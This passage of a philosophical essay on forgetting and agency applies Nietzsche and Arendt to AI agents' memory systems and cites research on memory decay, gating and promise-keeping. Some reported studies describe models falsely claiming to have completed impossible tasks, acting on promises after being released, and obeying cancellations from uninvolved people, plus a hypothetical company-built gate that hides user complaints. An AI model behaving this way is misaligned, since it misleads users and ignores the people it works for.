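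Now suppose instead that she also can't help acting on each memory. When she remembers a holiday she once wanted, she starts to plan it. When she remembers a quarrel, she resumes it, and when she remembers her old doubts about reading the manuscript, she has to decide again whether to read it. Thinking faster would not help, because she would only be diverted more often. She might do things that looked like actions from the outside, but she would never do anything because she had settled on it. This Olga seems not to be an agent, or to be one for only a few moments at a time.

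### The thesis that survives

This last Olga can't keep her past from governing her attention, which suggests a weaker thesis: an agent must be able to do so. "Attention" here must mean more than having something in mind, since the fast Olga has all her memories in mind at once and can still act. Walker uses a distinction from the philosopher Edmund Husserl. A person gives *primary* attention to whatever she has singled out, such as the keyboard in front of her, and *secondary* attention to things she merely notices, such as the view from the window or a stiff back. The fast Olga gives her memories secondary attention and keeps her primary attention on the manuscript. When memories take hold of Olga, they determine what she singles out.

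Hatzistavrou's account of decisions gives one reason to think that this ability is more than useful. He argues that resisting reconsideration is part of what a decision is, so someone who doesn't resist reopening the question hasn't yet decided. If he is right, a being that had to reopen every question whenever an old doubt came back could not decide anything, however much time it had.

This argument covers only agents that settle things in advance. The unlimited agent that Bratman and colleagues mention might never do so, because it could work out the best action again at every instant. Its past still would not govern it, because it would weigh each memory only by its present aims and give most memories no weight. It could therefore satisfy the weaker thesis without making decisions in the ordinary sense.

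The thesis requires that an agent be able to forget, but she need not always use that ability. Years of practice direct an experienced driver's attention, but she is no less an agent as long as she can turn it elsewhere when something unusual happens. Someone in deep grief may be unable to think of anything but the past for weeks. The thesis implies that her agency is impaired during that time, which matches how grieving people often describe themselves.

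The thesis is about all possible agents, so a single coherent counterexample would refute it. The counterexample would have to be a being that acts for reasons, keeps promises and changes course even though its past always determines what it attends to. The most promising candidate is a lucky version of Olga. Her memories still control her attention, but they happen to direct it where it ought to go. On Saturday she remembers the promise, goes to the manuscript, and has no distracting memory until she has finished it.

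Her behavior looks the same as Iris's. If being an agent only means behaving as one's reasons require, she is one, and the ability to resist the past only protects against bad luck. The better answer is that she does what her reasons require only by luck. She would have dropped the manuscript just as readily if a different memory had come up, so it is hard to believe that she read it *because* she had promised. But this answer assumes that acting for a reason involves some control over what one does, and a philosopher who rejects that assumption can reasonably reject the thesis too.

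The thesis also predicts that people whose memories constantly take over their attention will find it harder to carry out plans than people who remember just as much but can set their memories aside. If both groups did equally well, human agency would seem not to need this ability.

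## Does keeping a memory out of use count as forgetting? The case of AI agents

An agent may not need to lose any of its past if it can keep that past from governing its attention. Basu would count this ability as forgetting, but Frise usually wouldn't. Human examples don't settle much, because nobody can inspect how Marta's mind keeps an insult out of her thoughts. In a persisting AI agent, the mechanism is software, so its developers have to specify what happens to each memory.

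### How an agent remembers

Suppose Marta has used the same AI assistant for years. It runs on a language model, which writes text in response to a prompt and by itself retains nothing between sessions. The software around the model therefore keeps an external memory, which typically works in four steps.

1. **Writing.** After an exchange, a program (often the language model itself) turns what happened into short items, such as "A colleague called Marta's work second-rate."
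2. **Storing.** A database keeps each item with its date, the time of its last use, and an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. **Retrieving.** When Marta writes again, the program compares her message with the stored items and copies a few of them into the prompt.
4. **Answering.** The model reads the prompt and replies.

Forgetting can happen at any of these steps. The program may leave something out when it writes an item, or delete the item later. It may rank the item too low to retrieve, or not search the memory at all. The model may also fail to use an item that is in its prompt. In the harder tests of *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), one memory system put the correct, most recent value into the prompt 55 times, but the agent acted on it only 30 of those times.

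### Scoring two memories

*Salience weighting* means scoring stored items so that some come up more readily than others. The usual formula comes from *Generative Agents* (2023), which simulated the inhabitants of a small town. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) reports that most retrieval-based memories still use it. In its simplest form it is a sum:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency starts at 1 and shrinks by half a per cent for every hour since the program last retrieved the item. The language model rates the item's importance when it is first stored, from 1 for something like brushing one's teeth to 10 for a break-up. Relevance is the similarity between the embeddings of the item and the present situation. The program rescales all three scores to run from 0 to 1 across the whole store, so that none dominates.

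Suppose Marta asks her assistant who should join her project. The assistant has given the insult an importance score of 8 and an order for printer paper a score of 2. For simplicity, assume rescaling leaves the recency and relevance scores unchanged.

| Memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The insult, last retrieved 30 days ago | 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.61 |
| The paper order, stored 6 hours ago | 0.97 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 1.18 |

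If the prompt has room for only one of them, the insult goes in. If Marta had asked about printer paper instead, the two relevance scores might have been reversed. The insult would then have scored 0.91 and the order 1.88, so the insult would have been dormant, left out of the prompt with its record unchanged.

Retrieving an item also restores its recency to 1. If Marta asks about paper just after asking about the project, the insult and the order both score 1.88. A memory that has come up once is therefore more likely to come up again, even when it has little to do with the question. An agent with such a memory is a little like Nietzsche's dyspeptic, who is never done with anything.

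### Fading by formula

Some systems let an item's weight fade along a *Weibull curve*:

w = exp(−(t/η)^κ)

Here *t* is the item's age or the time since its last use, η (eta) sets how long fading takes, and κ (kappa) sets the shape of the curve. Suppose η is 30 days and the assistant has not used an item for 90 days. If κ is 1, the weight is exp(−3), or about 0.05. If κ is 0.5, it is exp(−√3), or about 0.18. The curve for κ = 0.5 is lower than the other before 30 days (0.73 against 0.90 at three days) and higher afterward. It falls quickly and then levels off, like the curves that Anderson and Schooler found in human memory and in newspaper headlines.

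Whether a memory counts as old depends on when *t* starts. *LiCoMemory* (2025) measures *t* from the date attached to a fact and uses the curve only to lower old facts in the ranking. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026), a conceptual proposal, measures it from the last successful retrieval. If Marta mentioned an allergy five years ago and her assistant uses the information every week, the fact is old by the first measure but fresh by the second.

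Lam and colleagues would also delete or archive any item whose weight falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.10 and η still at 30 days, an unused item would fall below it after 69 days if κ were 1 and after 159 days if κ were 0.5.

### Three systems and their tests

*Oblivion* (Rana, Hung and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes memories less accessible without deleting them. It groups memories by topic and gives each topic a retention score, exp(−*n*/*S*), where *n* is the number of conversation turns since the system last used the topic. *S* is larger for topics that have proved useful or come up often. After fifteen turns without use, a topic with an *S* of 15 still scores 0.37, while one with an *S* of 2 scores almost zero. Memories on the second topic then tend to drop out of the small buffer that the model works from, but they stay in the long-term store.

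Oblivion also uses *retrieval gating*, which controls whether stored memories enter current processing at all. Before searching the store, the model assesses whether the buffer contains enough to answer the question, and a second check measures how similar the buffer's contents are to the question. At first, either check can trigger a search, but in later rounds both must indicate that something is missing. After the model answers, the system strengthens only the memories that contributed to the answer.

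On LongMemEval, a set of 500 questions about long chat histories, Oblivion answered 90.6 per cent correctly with the model GPT-4.1-mini, compared with 89.0 per cent for ordinary retrieval. The gain was larger on one version of a test that mixes tasks into a continuing conversation, where Oblivion solved an average of 8.41 of 10 scenarios, compared with 6.29 for the same model given as much of the conversation as would fit. When much more talk separated a fact from the question about it, the lead narrowed to 6.70 against 6.42 out of 11, although Oblivion cost 73 per cent less to run. The main comparison is between versions of Oblivion with different layers of memory removed, not with and without the gate, so it doesn't show how much the gate contributed.

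*Remember When It Matters* (2026) describes a separate memory agent that runs beside the acting agent and judges whether a memory should enter the acting agent's next decision. This selective intervention worked better than exposing the acting agent to its memories directly.

*FadeMem* (Wei, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that deletes memories when they become too weak or go unused for too long. Memories fade along a Weibull curve, and the least important lose half their strength in 11.25 days in the long-term layer and 5.02 days in the short-term layer. Memories that the agent uses often, or that bear on recent conversation, fade more slowly. New information weakens older memories that contradict it, and a language model merges memories that overlap.

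After thirty simulated days, FadeMem retained 82.1 per cent of critical facts, such as users' preferences, while using 55 per cent of the storage. The memory program Mem0 retained 78.4 per cent while using 100 per cent of the storage. On LoCoMo, a public test of long conversations, FadeMem scored 29.4 on questions that combine several facts, against 28.4 for Mem0. When the researchers removed merging, FadeMem's score fell to 13.6, a bigger drop than when they removed the two-layer structure. Much of FadeMem's success may therefore come from merging memories rather than letting them fade.

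*Selective Forgetting* (Rusu, Khanzadeh and Alalfi, 2026) describes a system that stores memories as a graph, with nodes for people, events or preferences and edges for the relations between them. Each node's score combines how recently and how often the system has used it, how many connections it has, and how long ago it entered the graph. The system deletes any node that scores below 0.10. In a test, this removed 9.8 per cent of a graph's 27,021 nodes. The overlap between the system's answers and the correct ones hardly changed. The share of answers that a language model judged correct fell from 30.0 to 28.4 per cent, though that drop could be due to chance.

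The test shows that this graph could lose a tenth of its nodes with little harm. It doesn't show that the formula is a good way to choose which nodes to delete, because the researchers did not delete a tenth at random for comparison. They acknowledge this and say that comparison is the first thing they would add with a bigger budget. In a separate test, their graph also did worse than a plain store of past messages.

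The developers ran all these tests themselves, and some also designed the tests. Wei and colleagues built the thirty-day simulation, and Gu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *FSFM*, tested a similar system on records from an assistant run by their employer, China Mobile. Most of the tests also consist of questions about the past. A system can do well on them by forgetting little that matters, but they can hardly show whether forgetting something leaves an agent better off.

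### A clock, a doorkeeper and a stomach

Engineers call some forgetting "active", but they rarely mean what Nietzsche meant. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) classes gradual fading as passive and targeted removal as active. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) defines all forgetting as deliberate removal, including fading over time. Wei and colleagues describe the fading of memories in their own system as active forgetting. Nietzsche's faculty must do more than let impressions fade, but it needs neither a command nor a deletion.

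When a memory loses weight only because time has passed and nothing has refreshed it, the fading is close to the inertia that Nietzsche contrasted with active forgetting. A programmer built this fading and could switch it off, so one could object that it isn't mere inertia. But the proteins that erode a fruit fly's memories also belong to a mechanism that can be switched off, and they don't select memories for the fly's benefit either. FadeMem has a somewhat better claim to active forgetting, because its memories fade at different speeds depending on how the agent uses them.

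Oblivion's gate is more like Nietzsche's doorkeeper. It keeps the model from having to process its whole history at every turn, and Marta would not notice it working. However, Nietzsche's doorkeeper shuts out experiences before they reach consciousness, while Oblivion's gate controls the return of memories the agent already has. The gate also opens whenever the model seems to lack information. If Marta asks about the colleague who insulted her, it may well let the insult in because it is relevant. The gate responds only to what a question requires, so it has no way to separate useful memories from those their owner would do better to leave alone.

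Nietzsche also compares forgetting to digestion, which has a closer counterpart in FadeMem's merging of memories. Suppose the assistant has stored the insult, two harsh reviews and Marta's remark that she prefers criticism in writing. A merged item might record only that she prefers written criticism. The insult would then still affect how the assistant treats her, though no separate record of it would remain. But a merged summary can be wrong, and merging may not preserve what would be good for her.

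A memory that has faded in Oblivion resembles what Ricoeur called reserve forgetting, because it persists and a later question can bring it back. The agents in *When Does Memory Help?* that ignored correct information had not forgotten it in any useful sense, since it was in the prompt and they needed it. A memory can lack influence because something has gone wrong, so lack of influence alone doesn't make forgetting active.

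### A gate that somebody else built

Developers chose the numbers in these formulas. Rusu and colleagues set their weights by convention and did not tune them. A node that drops to 0.09 disappears whatever the agent is doing. One could therefore object that such forgetting is done *to* an agent, as when a government burns a file. If the company that runs Marta's assistant raised the threshold overnight, the assistant could lose hundreds of memories even though its tasks had not changed.

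But Marta did not design her doorkeeper either, since it came from evolution and upbringing. If an outside origin disqualified a mechanism, no human being would forget actively in Nietzsche's sense. In his account, the faculty belongs to a person because it serves the few functions that govern her. By the same standard, a gate is the agent's own to the extent that it responds to what the agent is trying to do.

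A fixed time threshold hardly responds to that. Oblivion's gate does better, since the model that has to answer also judges whether it needs more information. The system in *Agent-Controlled Forgetting for Tool-Using Agents* (Franke, 2026) gives the acting model still more control. After reading a tool's output, such as a long error log, the model can replace it in the prompt with a short note and send the original to an archive. It can't do this to the user's instructions or to its own earlier messages.

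In Franke's main test, an agent fixed a fault in an online shop and then took on an unrelated task. With this method, its final prompt was about a quarter as long as without it, and both versions passed the checks on the first task. But he ran only one session of each version, and a different pair of sessions showed no saving.

Training can make forgetting depend more closely on results. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a system called AgeMem, in which the agent itself decides when to store, retrieve and discard memories. Its developers reward the agent for succeeding at tasks, and it has learned to discard redundant items. The survey warns that an agent trained this way might delete information that matters for safety, and that its choices about what to discard are hard to explain.

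A critic can reply that designers are still in charge. Franke's model follows instructions to tidy its prompt, and a reminder appears once the text reaches about 40,000 tokens (the fragments of words that models process). AgeMem's developers chose what to reward. But people also learn from others what to let go of. If Marta forgot the insult by taking Höffding's advice and burying herself in new work, the forgetting would still be hers.

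Unlike evolution, which has no interests and can't go back and adjust Marta's memory, a company has interests and usually keeps control of the settings. It could arrange for an assistant to rarely retrieve users' complaints about the company. Such a gate might respond precisely to what each user asked and still serve the company, which makes it more like Connerton's repressive erasure than like a healthy faculty. The objection therefore works against fixed thresholds and gates that serve an outsider's purposes, but a gate can be an agent's own even though somebody else designed it.

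This assumes that an AI agent has purposes of its own that a gate could serve. If Marta's assistant only carries out her purposes, a good gate would be part of how *she* forgets, much as a secretary who screens her letters would be.

### A record that anyone can reopen

Even if the gate belongs to the agent, one might still say that the agent has not forgotten anything, because the record is intact and the gate can open at any time. Franke's archive makes this plausible, since the note that replaces a tool's output includes a reference the model can use to recover the exact original. A woman who files a letter and writes down where she put it has not forgotten the letter. Franke says he uses "forgetting" to mean removal from the active prompt, not deletion from storage.

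On the other hand, if a memory that could return did not count as forgotten, people would forget much less than anyone supposes. If the old meeting room reminded Marta of the insult after years, it would be odd to conclude that she had never forgotten it. Similarly, Ryan, Tonegawa and colleagues used light to revive a mouse's fear of a chamber, but this did not show that the mouse had remembered the chamber before the light came on. An engineer who opens an agent's database can see what is stored there, but not what the agent could have retrieved by itself.

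So whether a memory counts as forgotten depends on who can reopen the record, and how easily. Franke's model has a note of what is missing and a command that restores it, so the memory is at most dormant. An item that has faded in Oblivion leaves no note of its own, though a summary of its topic remains in the buffer. If no question the agent is likely to meet would bring the item back, it is out of reach, and even Frise could call it forgotten. But when Oblivion does search, it searches the whole store, so a well-chosen question may bring back an item unused for years. Many of its faded memories are probably dormant too.

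Researchers who test deletion use both standards. Yang (2026), in *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting*, compared thirteen memory configurations, including some built on Yang's own system. The study counted a fact as forgotten if it did not appear in the first ten search results. Zhang and colleagues reject that kind of standard because an assistant may fail to find a secret that its surviving records still reveal. In one of their deletion tests, an assistant answered 17.3 per cent of the questions using its own search, but 98.7 per cent when the researchers gave it those records directly.

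That assistant might seem to have forgotten most of the secrets by Yang's standard, but by the other it had forgotten almost none. Each standard suits a different purpose. If Marta only wants an assistant to leave old quarrels out of its planning, it may be enough that its searches don't return them. If she has told it about a colleague's illness, the colleague needs that information to be beyond anyone's reach, which a gate can't ensure. Current systems seldom put information beyond reach even when a user asks outright. In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that none of the systems they tested fully carried out more than 1.5 per cent of such requests.

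A gate also differs from healthy forgetting because an item in a database doesn't change while the gate is shut. For Nietzsche, the mind digests an experience behind the closed door. In *Generative Agents*, the language model rates an item's importance when the item is first stored. If the agent retrieves the insult eight years later, the wording is the same and the importance score is still 8 out of 10.

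## Could an AI agent that keeps everything act, promise and begin anew?

Suppose Marta's assistant stored every exchange word for word, deleted nothing, and added every record that resembled the present task to its prompt. If action, promising, renewal and a healthy relation to the past all depend on forgetting, this assistant should be incapable of all four. Researchers have tested agents fairly close to this one, but they were not testing Nietzsche's or Arendt's claims, so we can only infer what their results imply about these four goods.

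### Repeating old answers

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of managing an agent's memory. It tested three agents. One answered questions about health records by writing code (2,392 tasks), one predicted a path for a car (2,000), and one identified attacks on networked devices (1,200). Each started with 100 or 180 examples. For every new task, the agent retrieved the one to four most similar past tasks, along with what it had done in each, and used them as a guide. The table shows how often the agents succeeded.

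| What the memory kept | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the starting examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Outputs that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| The same, minus unhelpful records | 32.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% |
| Outputs that passed a check against the right answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
| The same, minus unhelpful records | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |

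The agents that kept everything did worse than agents that never stored anything new, though the difference was negligible on the network-attack task. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to what they call *experience-following*: the more a task resembles a stored one, the more the agent's output resembles the stored output. If Marta's assistant once counted a grant twice in her budget, it will retrieve that budget when it prepares next year's and will probably count the grant twice again, adding a second bad example to its memory.

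The errors seem to have mattered more than the amount stored. When the researchers replaced the driving agent's stored outputs with correct ones, the agent did better, and keeping everything worked about as well as keeping only what a language model had approved.

These agents acted readily, unlike Nietzsche's man who could not forget, but their past determined too much of what they did. They are more like Nietzsche's antiquarian, who honours whatever is old.

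Deleting records helped only when the agent had a reliable way to choose them. The "unhelpful" records were those the agent had used several times with poor average results. Removing them improved all three agents when the researchers judged results against the right answers, which an agent at work doesn't usually have. When a language model judged the results, the deletions lowered the network agent's score by more than seven percentage points. An agent might also get the benefit by keeping the old budget and marking it as a mistake. Xiong and colleagues didn't test labels, but their explanation suggests that labels could work if the model followed them.

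A second study, *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Marklund and colleagues, 2023), supports a narrower claim than the one in a Rice Business Wisdom article about it. The article, *How Does AI Decide What Is Worth Remembering?*, comes from the university where one of the researchers works and reports that "larger-memory systems became less flexible" under tight computing limits.

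Kumar and colleagues trained small neural networks to recognise handwritten digits whose pixels and labels they had shuffled. Each new shuffle was a new task. Every other task used the same shuffle, and the other shuffles appeared only once. At each step, the network learned from sixteen new images and sixteen old ones from a store. They measured accuracy on the new images, averaged over the whole run.

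An agent with room for 1,000 old images did about as well as one with room for a million, although it soon forgot the tasks that never returned. The larger store therefore brought little benefit here, but it did no harm. The result about rigidity comes from comparing two agents that both had room for a million images. The researchers periodically wiped one of them, emptying its store and starting its network afresh. With 1,000 units in each layer of the network, wiping was a clear handicap when tasks lasted 2,000 steps, but made little difference when they lasted 20,000, because the agent had time to relearn. The researchers then repeated the longer tasks with 100, 25 and 10 units per layer. As the network shrank, the wiped agent overtook the other, and with ten units the agent that was never wiped became less accurate over time.

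Machine-learning researchers call this a loss of *plasticity*, the ability to keep learning. This result fits Nietzsche's view that how much of the past someone can bear depends on their plastic power, since the same history harmed the small network but not the large one. But the small network had to fit everything it learned into a few adjustable numbers. Marta's assistant keeps its records in a database outside the model, so storing another year of records would not use up the model's capacity in this way.

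### A promise in a database

Suppose the assistant promises Tomas in January to check his references on 1 June, and saves a record of the promise. Like the note in Marta's diary, this record could survive even if the assistant no longer willed what it had promised, so it is not yet a memory of the will.

Some agents make promises they could never keep. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, gave models 293 requests, such as to remind the user to pay the rent tomorrow. In one version, the models had no tools and would not run again until the user wrote. Four fairly small models promised the impossible, or claimed to have done it already, in 45.9 per cent of their responses. A more advanced model, GPT-6.1 Sol, did so in 4.4 per cent, though this model also graded the responses. Nietzsche thought that a promise requires the promiser to vouch for their own future, which a model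 that won't be running tomorrow morning cannot do.

Even when an agent can act later, it may miss the moment. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tests whether agents can keep up an activity through a simulated week while carrying out other tasks as they fall due. The best agent scored 65.1 per cent on a measure that counts both missed and mistimed tasks. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) separates three facts about an intention, none of which guarantees the next: the agent still has it, the time to act on it has come, and the agent has acted.

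But even if the assistant does check the references on 1 June, it might only be obeying an instruction that turned up in its prompt. The fact that the model is idle for most of the spring doesn't prove that it can't go on willing something, since Marta also sleeps, and can go for weeks without thinking of a promise she means to keep. Her will lasts as a readiness to act in certain ways, and a program could have such a readiness too.

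If the assistant still willed what it had promised, its other actions would show it. If someone in May offered it a job that would take up all of 1 June, it would decline or rearrange the work. If the library catalogue was down on the day, it would look for another way to check the references. It would drop the promise for an emergency but not for a more interesting task. If Tomas said he no longer needed the check, it would stop. An assistant that only carried out a stored instruction could do the job on a normal day and fail all of these tests.

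The tests are a suggestion based on what Nietzsche, Bratman and Raz say about promises and plans. If an assistant passed them, its promise would work much as promises do in reliable people. The tests could not show whether the assistant also *felt* a desire to keep its word, which Nietzsche's phrase "active desire" may imply. None of the tests requires the assistant to have forgotten anything.

### Released by others, steered by the record

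Arendt thought that people begin again when others release them. This idea is harder to apply to an agent that keeps everything, because its record can still affect what it does after Tomas has released it.

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* In a simulated office chat, an assistant promised a team member to do something later, such as book a room once the agenda was final. Somebody then cancelled the request, other messages followed, and the agenda became final. One small model, Qwen3.5-9B, booked the room in 69 per cent of runs even though the person it had promised had cancelled directly. It often acknowledged the cancellation and then ignored it. Two of the larger models never made this mistake.

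Wei and colleagues showed each model a note of the open promise and the person it was made to, but left out the cancellation. Of the four models they discuss most closely on this point, three did worse with the note than without it. Gemma, one of the three, carried out 74 per cent of the promises from which it had been released, up from 53 per cent without the note. The figure was 32 per cent when the note also recorded the release, and 4 per cent when Gemma kept and updated its own list of promises.

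So the remedy was a fuller record. This supports Arendt's view that people can release one another without forgetting, but adds that the release has to reach whatever guides the agent. The release also has to come from the right person. Without a rule about who could cancel, GPT-6.1 Sol dropped its promise in 83 per cent of runs when an uninvolved colleague told it to. Models that kept their own lists often recorded such cancellations as valid. If only Tomas can forgive Marta for the lost fellowship, only he, or someone he names, should be able to release the assistant.

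Releasing an agent from a promise is simpler than forgiving it for a failure. Suppose the assistant gets half of Tomas's references wrong, and he forgives it and sends another list. Because the new task resembles the old one, the bad list returns to the prompt as a model to follow. Tomas has given the assistant a second chance, but nothing that guides its work has changed. If a correction were always stored and retrieved with the bad list, the assistant could do better without forgetting anything. The correction would be rather like one of Nietzsche's second natures.

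Deleting the bad list would not necessarily give the assistant a fresh start. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) points out that information may already have influenced an agent's plans and commitments before the agent forgets it. The model also has an older past in its training data. In *Wherever there is AI there is memory* (2025), the political theorist Carl Öhman argues that the past itself gains agency through AI, and he fears that it will increasingly dominate the present. He is writing about training data rather than an agent's stored memories, but if he is right, an assistant with an empty database would still act from a past.

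Wiping the model too, as Kumar and colleagues did with their network, would remove that past. It is unclear whether the result would be the same agent beginning again or a new one. In self-renewal, the agent that begins again must be one that existed before, so a complete wipe is a poor model for it. *Mortal Machines* (2025) raises the related question of whether machines can die if people can copy, pause, reset or erase them.

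### A grievance without a feeling

An agent's stored past can also harm its dealings with others. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play games in which everyone gains if all cooperate but each player is tempted to cheat. They tested seven models on four games, for up to 500 rounds, and varied how many earlier rounds the players could see, from none to eighty.

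Models often cooperated poorly when they could see no history, and showing them a few earlier rounds usually helped. But in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation declined as the visible history grew longer. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1 per cent of the time when it could see two earlier rounds, and 20.6 per cent when it could see eighty. One betrayal provoked another, and both stayed in the visible history for many rounds.

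To check whether the length of the prompts alone caused the problem, the researchers replaced the real history with an invented one of the same length in which everyone had cooperated. Much of the cooperation returned, so the harm came mainly from what the history contained.

Nothing in the experiment shows that the models suffered, so their conduct may not be *ressentiment* if that requires a felt grievance. They also retaliated immediately, unlike Nietzsche's resentful man, so their conduct is closer to what Arendt called vengeance.

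Marta's assistant could come closer to ressentiment. Suppose it stores an insult from her colleague and therefore leaves him off a list of possible collaborators. Later it sees that he has never worked with her and writes a summary calling him uncooperative. After some years it may rate everyone in his field as difficult. The insult, which nobody openly acted on, has then changed the standards by which the assistant judges people. Nietzsche blamed this part of ressentiment for a whole morality. The colleague would lose the same opportunities whether or not the assistant felt anything.

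Feeling still matters to some philosophical accounts of resentment. Nietzsche advised the sick person to stop reacting in order to save strength, which makes no sense for an agent that does not tire. Améry's resentment was a protest on behalf of the people the Nazis had murdered, and a low score in a database is not a protest. It seems that an agent without feelings could have the distorting effects of ressentiment without the suffering, and that these effects are enough to make its relation to the past unhealthy for people.

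Liu and colleagues also raised cooperation without forgetting. They trained the model Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about the long-term future, taken from one of the games. With eighty rounds still in view, its cooperation rose by 15 to 79 percentage points across the four games. Stopping models from reasoning step by step before they chose also often reduced the decline.

### Why something always gets left out

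The assistant imagined so far may be impossible. Boyle, in *Why AI must learn to forget*, argues that no finite system can store and process everything, and that machines with infallible memories would lose some of the benefits of forgetting. A database can hold a lifetime of text, so the prompt is a tighter limit than storage. Waites (2026), in *The Agent That Doesn’t Know Itself*, puts a model's working memory at 200,000 tokens, or perhaps a million. If Marta and her assistant exchanged 5,000 tokens a day, even a million would be full in less than seven months. After that, some of the past would have to stay out of the prompt. On this argument, every actual agent with a long enough history forgets in some sense, so none can show that agency is possible without forgetting.

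The argument is sound, but it establishes only a very weak form of forgetting. A record left out of today's prompt is still stored, and the agent may retrieve it to answer tomorrow's question. The limit also does not ensure that the right records are left out. The agents that Xiong and colleagues tested retrieved at most four records at a time, and they still chose ones that led them to repeat their mistakes.

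The limit also doesn't explain how an agent can keep its past from governing its attention, which may be the one ability that agency really requires. In Liu and colleagues' games, all eighty rounds fitted into the prompt, so nothing forced the models to leave any out. In 10 of the 28 combinations, the models still cooperated at least 95 per cent of the time at every length of history. The games are simple, and those models may have had few betrayals in their history. But the version of Mistral-7B that had learned to reason about the future did much better than the original with the same number of rounds in the prompt.
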